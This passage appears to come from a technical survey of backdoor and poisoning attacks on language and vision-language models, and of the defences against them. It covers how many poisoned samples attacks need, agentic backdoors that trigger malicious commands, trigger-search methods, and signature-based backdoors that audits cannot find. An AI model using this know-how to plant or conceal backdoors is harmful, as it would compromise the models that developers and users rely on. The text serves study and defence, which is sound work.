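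The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training data, comes from text-only models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more data. The backdoor was meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

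They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In a separate experiment, they continued pretraining an existing model, Pythia, with a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same batch, so they suspect that success depends on how many training steps include poison.

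These results may not carry over to image triggers in VLMs. Suppose a frozen encoder gives exactly the same embedding for a picture with and without a patch. If the training set has $n$ poisoned and $N$ clean examples with the same question, the model can't tell them apart. The loss is lowest when it gives the target answer with probability

$$p = \frac{n}{n+N}.$$

If the model cannot distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones, the probability it learns for the target answer is the poisoned share of the data. With 200 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, that is about 1%, and doubling both numbers doesn't change it. A model that picks the most probable answer will then never give the target. If the trigger is unmistakable, the clean examples contain no evidence against its link to the target, so adding more of them weakens the attack little. A rare string in a language model's input is close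 to this second case. A small patch seen through a frozen encoder can be anywhere between the two.

The fine-tuning experiments also limited the number of examples that compete most directly with the backdoor. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. When they enlarged the dataset, they added ordinary, harmless tasks, which don't contradict the backdoor. In a VLM with a faint image trigger, any clean picture might contradict the backdoor.

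The results on VLMs are mixed. Liang and colleagues put the same 116 poisoned examples into a larger dataset, which lowered their share from 0.5% to 0.16%. On COCO, the success rate of a plain patch fell from 37.3% to 26.8%, but that of a blended picture rose from 30.7% to 37.2%. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, though the two datasets also taught different tasks. But comparing 30 examples with a patch in a fixed corner to 200 with a patch at random positions shows that the number alone doesn't predict success.

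Beyond some point, adding poisoned examples makes almost no difference. In *Phantasia*, raising their number from 1,000 to 3,000 changed the attack success rate only from 20.42% to 20.51% for captions and from 73.07% to 73.27% for questions about pictures. The low rate for captions must therefore have a cause other than a shortage of poisoned examples.

Triggers also differ in how much poison they need, even in text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the data and counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a family of ordinary-looking file paths succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, and a string of rare symbols on 10.5%. They chose both triggers by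 hand, so a large difference between triggers doesn't by itself show that finding a good one requires a search.

### What a fair test would report

A fair test of query-based search would have to separate the effect of the search from the trigger's length, its position, the amount of poison and luck. It would report:

- The number of queries, including those from failed attempts, and whether the model returned embeddings, scores or text. If the search retrains a surrogate, the number of retrainings belongs here too.
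- Results for random triggers with the same length, position and set of characters or pixels. A single random trigger isn't enough, because it may be unusually good or bad. If the search contributes nothing, its trigger has a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random ones.
- Results for each trigger trained alone, as well as for each trigger shown alone to a model trained on both. Only the first kind of test shows whether a patch can work when the model has no text trigger to rely on.
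- Several poisoning rates, including some at which simple triggers fail. The tester should also keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data. A useful summary would be how many examples each trigger needs to reach, say, 90% success.
- Victims that played no part in the search, with different encoders and different parts trained. In *BackdoorVLM*, the same patch at a 5% poisoning rate achieved perceptual hijack anywhere from 45.7% to 99.9% of the time, depending on which parts of LLaVA the researchers tuned and how.
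- Repeated training runs, and the success of the same trigger on a model trained without poison. If results typically vary by 5 points from run to run, a tester needs about eight runs per trigger before a 5-point difference is twice its standard error.

Such a test is feasible at a small scale. Testing one searched trigger and 19 random ones at three poisoning rates on two victim models would take 120 training runs. If each run took 20 minutes, as Lin and colleagues needed for LLaVA, the test would take 40 hours of computing. Running each combination eight times would take about 13 days on one machine.

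## Detecting poisoned data and hidden triggers

A developer can look for poisoned examples in the training data, test the finished model for a backdoor, or clean each image before the model processes it. A company that sells access to a model can also limit what the model's outputs reveal. Researchers have tested most of these defences on CLIP or on ordinary image classifiers, so it is less clear how well they protect VLMs that write text.

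### Filtering the training data

Poisoned pictures share a feature, the trigger, that clean pictures lack. A model that learns to respond to it tends to give these pictures embeddings far from those of clean ones. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, used this to find poison in CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. They could still download about 2.3 million of its examples. Their method works like this:

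1. Train CLIP on all the data, including any poison.
2. Compare each picture's embedding with those in a random batch of 2,048 examples, and find its 16 nearest neighbours.
3. Measure the distance to the 16th neighbour, and compare it with the same distance for each of the neighbours.
4. Remove the examples that stand out most and train a new model on the rest.

If $r(q)$ is the distance from picture $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N(q)$ is the set of those $k$ neighbours, the simplest form of the score is

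$$s(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N(q)} \frac{r(q)}{r(o)}.$$

A picture scores 2 if its 16th neighbour is 0.6 away and each of its neighbours is 0.3 away from its own 16th neighbour. A picture in a region of even density scores about 1. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), the version used for the results below, also raises each ratio of distances to a power that depends on how quickly the number of data points grows with distance from that neighbour.

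At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains an average of 0.2 poisoned examples, so a poisoned picture's neighbours are nearly all clean and far away. At 5%, a batch contains about 100, so a poisoned picture's 16 nearest neighbours could all be poisoned too. Yet the plain distance to the 16th neighbour still separated a patch attack from clean data almost perfectly, so the poisoned pictures must also lie farther from one another than clean pictures usually do. DAO failed at 10% with 16 neighbours but worked with 256.

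The table shows results for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The AUC is the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | AUC | Clean examples flagged when the filter catches 95% of the poison | ASR without filtering | ASR after removing 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 99.86% | 0.28% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
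| Patch, only on pictures whose captions already name the target | 0.07% | 97.06% | 11.45% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Second picture blended in | 0.1% | 99.88% | 0.03% | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| Regular wave pattern | 0.1% | 99.69% | 0.05% | 67.3% | 0.2% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 99.62% | 0.27% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 0.1% | 98.76% | 4.30% | 74.7% | 15.0% |

Poisoned examples are so rare here that most flagged examples are clean even when the AUC is nearly perfect. In the patch attack, catching 95% of the about 230 poisoned examples also means flagging about 6,400 clean ones. But discarding clean examples did little harm. Removing a tenth of the data after the patch attack lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Some of the examples with the highest detection scores were useless anyway, such as placeholder images for pictures no longer online.

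With three triggers, 0.1% of the data is about 2,300 examples, so a filter that catches 95% of them leaves 115, which may explain why the backdoor partly survived. When Huang and colleagues retrained on the filtered data with an extra objective that compares images with one another, the ASR fell to 0.3% or less for every attack in the table.

They also tested the trigger that Sun and colleagues optimised while training a surrogate model. It succeeded 98.3% of the time on ResNet-50, but in this test the poison was no harder to find than with the plain patch. The detection AUC was 99.86% for both.

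Detection was less reliable with a ViT-B/16 encoder, where DAO's AUC ranged from 70.8% to 98.2%. The lowest figure was for the patch with unchanged captions, an attack that succeeded only 19% of the time on that encoder. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data.

Scoring the whole dataset takes 15 minutes on four data-centre GPUs. But the developer must first train a model on the suspect data, which takes about 100 GPU-hours for CC3M, and must train again after filtering.

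### Triggers optimised to stand out

A developer who freezes a public image encoder could apply the same idea before any training by running the suspect pictures through that encoder. An ordinary patch might escape this check because it barely changes the frozen encoder's output. VL-Trojan's image trigger is easier to detect because its objective pushes triggered pictures away from clean ones and towards one another, which helps the VLM learn the backdoor but also separates the poisoned pictures in a way a filter could pick up.

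In VL-Trojan's main test, the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data, so a batch of 2,048 would contain about 10 poisoned pictures. Measuring distance to 16 neighbours would therefore reach beyond the poisoned cluster to clean pictures. This suggests that Huang and colleagues' filter would work, but they didn't test it on VL-Trojan.

Liang and colleagues themselves propose three defences against their attack, none of which they tested:

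- Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of pictures. Keep the pairs that are very similar, then discard the pictures in those pairs that are unlike the rest of the dataset.
- Transform the pictures or add noise to them before tuning, so that the trigger's embedding is no longer consistent.
- After training, give the model a more detailed system prompt with specific instructions and clean examples.

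A GPU can run the similarity check quickly on a dataset of this size, since about 23,000 pictures make roughly 270 million pairs. Adding clean examples to the prompt looks less promising as a defence, because it didn't weaken the attack in the VL-Trojan paper's own tests.

An image filter could miss the black-box version of VL-Trojan, whose patch doesn't separate poisoned pictures from clean ones in the victim's encoder. A developer should therefore also check the instructions for a text trigger. The attacker chooses that trigger for its effect on an instruction's embedding, so the poisoned instructions may stand out in a text encoder. Counting unusual strings might also work, since the same string appears in all 116 poisoned instructions.

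Poison that imitates a real concept is harder to find by looking for outliers. Shadowcast gives a salad photograph nearly the same embedding as a hamburger photograph, so it sits among ordinary hamburger pictures. Comparing the embeddings of each picture and its caption might reveal the mismatch, at least if the developer uses an encoder similar to the attacker's.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

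A developer who buys or downloads a model may never see its training data, but can still search for a small pattern that makes the model give the same output for almost any picture. This search, called trigger inversion, is easier than the attacker's because the developer can test every candidate pattern on the trained model, while the attacker has to predict what a model will learn.

Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from 2019, solves the following problem for each possible target class $y_t$:

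$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big((1-m)\odot x_i + m \odot \Delta,\; y_t\big) + \beta\|m\|_1 .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the pattern, and the mask $m$ controls how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered pictures to class $y_t$, and the second penalises large masks. In a clean model, it usually takes a large pattern to push every picture into one class. If a much smaller pattern works for one class than for the others, the model may have a backdoor.

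Huang and colleagues used a similar search to investigate 798 pictures of a birthday cake in CC3M. The pictures are very alike and share the same caption, and the researchers suspected that they had created a backdoor by accident. The patterns they recovered succeeded on 92.4% of ImageNet pictures for their own CLIP model and 98.9% for a public one trained on a larger dataset. As a control, they searched for a pattern that makes pictures match "great white shark", and reached 45.4% and 13.1% in two attempts. The control search was at a disadvantage because it began from random values, while the other began from a picture of the cake. Even so, the 45.4% result shows that inversion can partly succeed on a class with no known backdoor.

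*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applies trigger inversion to the case where a company pays a provider to adapt CLIP to its task. The provider leaves both encoders frozen and trains a small network that produces artificial prompt words for each image. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in this network, where methods that only examine the encoders won't find it.

The auditor needs the model's weights, a list of possible target classes and 1,000 unlabelled pictures unrelated to the task. For each class $c$, the auditor uses gradients to look for a faint pattern $\delta$ that maximises

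$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[\ell_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \neq c}\ell_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big] \quad \text{where} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}.$$

$D$ is the set of pictures, and $\ell_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. The formula measures how far the score for class $c$ exceeds the highest score among the other classes. After 32 steps per class, the auditor checks how often each pattern works and how low its loss is. The model fails the audit if one class is much easier to force than the rest.

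Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 50 models, one clean and four with different backdoors for each of ten datasets. It judged 47 correctly (94%), but calling every model backdoored would have been correct for 40. A better measure is the AUC, here the probability that a backdoored model gets a higher score than a clean one. It was 0.973 for CLIP-Inspector, 0.687 for an older method, Pixel Backdoor, and 0.495, no better than chance, for Neural Cleanse. Both older methods look for changes to a small number of pixels, while most of the triggers in this test altered the whole picture. CLIP-Inspector checked 50 classes in under an hour on one GPU, compared with six to eight hours for the older methods.

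The three errors were one false alarm and two missed backdoors, all on datasets whose classes CLIP struggles to distinguish. Ten clean models are too few to estimate how often an honest provider would fail the audit. The threshold also seems low, at two standard deviations above the average class. If the scores of 50 classes followed a bell curve, the highest would exceed the threshold in about two-thirds of clean models. The scores evidently don't follow one, but an auditor would be wise to calibrate the threshold on models known to be clean, as Jindal and colleagues recommend.

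They also tested a provider who knows about the audit and trains the model to respond only to a very exact version of the trigger. They report finding 8 of these 10 backdoors, compared with 38 of 40 in the main test. That count excludes the detection on one dataset because the recovered pattern worked less than half the time. By the same rule, a second detection should be excluded because its pattern worked only 31.5% of the time. That would leave 7 of 10. But requiring such an exact trigger also reduced its average success from 99% to 64%.

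A recovered pattern can also help repair the model. Jindal and colleagues briefly tuned the backdoored models on correctly labelled pictures containing the recovered pattern, and the average ASR fell from 84.4% to 6.1% with hardly any change in clean accuracy. This step requires some labelled data.

For a VLM that writes text, the auditor doesn't have a short list of possible targets. The auditor can feasibly test a few hundred words such as "banana", but not every sentence an attacker might choose. CLIP-Inspector also looks only for image patterns, so it wouldn't find a text trigger.

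### The same search with queries alone

A defender without access to a model's weights can use the same gradient-free methods as attackers. *Black-Box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong et al., 2021) introduced B3D, which reconstructs triggers from a model's outputs, and tested it on hundreds of image models. B3D needs the model's confidence scores to estimate gradients with natural evolution strategies.

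*AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) showed that a defender can detect a backdoor without the model's scores, using only the class it picks. Ordinary trigger inversion is very hard with so little information, because most small changes to a pattern leave the predicted class the same.

They therefore search for an adversarial perturbation instead. If $\mu = m \odot \Delta$, a picture with the trigger is $x_i + \mu - m \odot x_i$. Dropping the last term leaves an ordinary perturbed picture, and they prove that

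$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(x_i + \mu - m \odot x_i,\, y_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(x_i + \mu,\, y_t) + C\|\mu\|_0 ,$$

where $\|\mu\|_0$ is the number of values the pattern changes and $C$ is a constant. A perturbation that makes the right-hand side small must make the trigger's loss small too. The defender can estimate gradients for this problem from random nudges.

The resulting perturbation is usually spread over the picture in a clean model, but often has a sharp peak where the patch belongs in a model with a patch backdoor. On CIFAR-10, about 47% of the perturbations for the backdoored class had no unusual peak, so a single picture is not enough. If the results for different pictures were independent, the chance of missing the peak on all ten of ten pictures would be $0.47^{10}$, or about 0.05%. Guo, Li and Liu therefore take the highest peak over several pictures.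 They report an overall accuracy of at least 86.7% across three tasks, with 40 clean pictures per class.

The method is designed for small patches, on the argument that a trigger spread across the whole picture would make a model impractically sensitive to small changes. But blended pictures have since worked well as triggers in both CLIP and VLMs, and a blended trigger might not produce a clear peak.

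*DeBackdoor* (2025) finds triggers by querying the model, using simulated annealing, the same technique as the attack LFBA. It is meant for defenders with one suspect model, little data and no access to the weights. In tests covering eight attacks, five model architectures and five datasets, it did better than the detection methods it was compared with, even though they had fewer restrictions.

### Removing the trigger from a picture

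Even if no one has checked the training data or the model, a defence can try to remove the trigger from each picture before the model uses it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, do this with a method called CLIPGuard. It needs the embeddings that CLIP returns but not the weights, and it has four stages:

1. Divide the picture into a grid, cover one cell at a time and measure how far the embedding moves. A small trigger that controls the embedding should cause a large shift when something covers it.
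2. Use SAM, a public model that outlines objects, to find the exact shapes in the most sensitive cells.
3. Remove each shape, fill the gap with plausible background and compute a score, $\alpha\,\Delta e + \beta\,\Delta\text{Sim}$. Here $\Delta e$ is the change in the embedding, and $\Delta\text{Sim}$ is the drop in similarity to the texts that originally matched the picture best.
4. Keep the filled-in version of any region whose score is above a threshold.

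An important object can also strongly affect the embedding, so the method may remove a dog's head as well as a patch. That is probably one reason it lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tuned CLIP's image encoder on data that was 10% poisoned. The table gives averages over four older attacks and three newer ones.

| Test | ASR, no defence | ASR, CLIPGuard | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, CLIPGuard |
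|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, older attacks | 98.4% | 3.2% | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| STL-10, newer attacks | 96.6% | 3.5% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet subset, older attacks | 98.1% | 4.2% | 58.3% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet subset, newer attacks | 97.4% | 3.2% | 58.1% | 55.0% |

With an 8-by-8 grid, cleaning took 0.16 seconds per picture on STL-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.95 seconds on the ImageNet subset. The best of the four competing defences left average attack success rates between 19% and 34%, although those methods change the model or its prompts instead of the picture.

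Some of these results are hard to interpret. The ImageNet subset has only ten classes, chosen because they are easy to tell apart, so an accuracy of 58% without any defence is surprisingly low. The poisoned tuning may have damaged the encoder, and an undamaged one might respond differently. Two of the competing defences also have exactly the same ASR on both datasets for one of the newer attacks, which suggests a copying error. CLIPGuard cut the success of a blended trigger from 97.3% to 6.2% on STL-10, even though that trigger covers the whole picture. Removing one part may weaken the trigger enough to explain the drop, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't show that it does.

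One of the newer attacks uses misleading words written in the picture. The words can fool CLIP even when its training data wasn't poisoned, so success against this attack shows that the method can also remove some adversarial content.

The method may transfer poorly to VLMs with a frozen image encoder. In the tests, the backdoor was in the encoder, so covering the trigger changed the embedding substantially. With a frozen encoder, covering an ordinary patch may barely change the embedding, even if the rest of the model has learned to respond to the patch. VL-Trojan's optimised patch should be easier to locate than an ordinary one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test either case, or an attacker who knows how the defence works.

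### Restricting the interface

A company can make query-based searches harder by returning less information. Withholding embeddings blocks VL-Trojan's text search, and rounding the scores forces an attacker who estimates gradients to make larger changes to the input or use more queries. But hiding scores doesn't make searching impossible, because Guo, Li and Liu's method needs only the model's predicted class.

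The company can also look for repeated, similar queries, because an attacker who estimates gradients from small random changes has to send long runs of nearly identical pictures. The company could store a compact fingerprint of each recent picture and slow down or review accounts that send hundreds of close matches. It would have to allow for honest customers who also send similar pictures, such as successive frames of a video. An attacker could spread the queries over several accounts, so the company would need to compare traffic between accounts too.

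These restrictions also affect defenders. An outside auditor can't run B3D without confidence scores or CLIPGuard without embeddings. Defenders' queries also look much like an attack, since covering each cell of an 8-by-8 grid produces 64 versions of the same picture. A company that limits its public interface could give auditors separate access with full scores and no alarms.

Watching for suspicious queries and hiding the model's scores don't help when the attacker uses a surrogate model. The attacker searches for a trigger on their own computer, and the poison reaches the developer through a dataset, so the search never touches the developer's model. Liang and colleagues made both of their triggers this way in their black-box test. The measures also don't stop attackers who pick a trigger by hand. Restricting the interface mainly protects against adversarial images, which an attacker can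 optimise directly on the deployed model.

### Backdoors that queries can't find

Every search described so far assumes that a candidate close to the real trigger will have some visible effect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can build a backdoor for which this assumption is false.

In one example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a hidden check based on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The check treats part of an application as a signature on the rest and changes the model's decision only if the signature is valid. To get a loan approved, the company alters minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that they encode a valid signature.

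Without the key, the bank has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, however many times it tests the model. If a random application passed the check with probability $2^{-128}$, a bank that tried a million applications a second would need about $10^{25}$ years to find one that passes. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even if it can query both.

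Trigger inversion fails here because no single pattern works on every input. Each application needs its own signature, so someone who has seen several altered applications still can't make a new one. A nearly correct signature has no more effect than a random one, so a search can't find the right signature through gradual improvement.

This result covers testers who can only send queries, and someone who examines the network's weights might notice the extra check. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also hide a backdoor from testers who have the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and doesn't extend to networks as complex as VLMs.

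A malicious trainer can write the hidden check directly into the model, while someone who only contributes data has to teach the backdoor through examples, using a training procedure that someone else controls. A model trained in the ordinary way is very unlikely to learn to verify a cryptographic signature from a few hundred poisoned pictures. It learns simpler patterns, such as a patch or an odd word, and usually responds to approximate versions of them too, so trigger inversion may be able to find them. The developer can also inspect the poisoned examples, which remain in the dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise think that a backdoor planted through data poisoning would probably be detectable, although they base this on earlier defences rather than a proof.

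CLIP-Inspector tests its audit against a provider that also controls the training but plants the backdoor with ordinary optimisation. The good results therefore don't show that the audit would detect a backdoor planted by a more sophisticated provider.

A customer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it, but the options are limited. Further training may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make their signature backdoor survive it. Adding random noise to each input can break the trigger, but the customer has to know roughly how large the trigger's changes are, and too much noise makes the model useless. The trainer could also prove mathematically that they ran the agreed training algorithm with properly chosen random numbers. The proof would take a lot of computation, and it wouldn't protect against data poisoning, since an honest trainer who uses poisoned data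 also produces a backdoored model.
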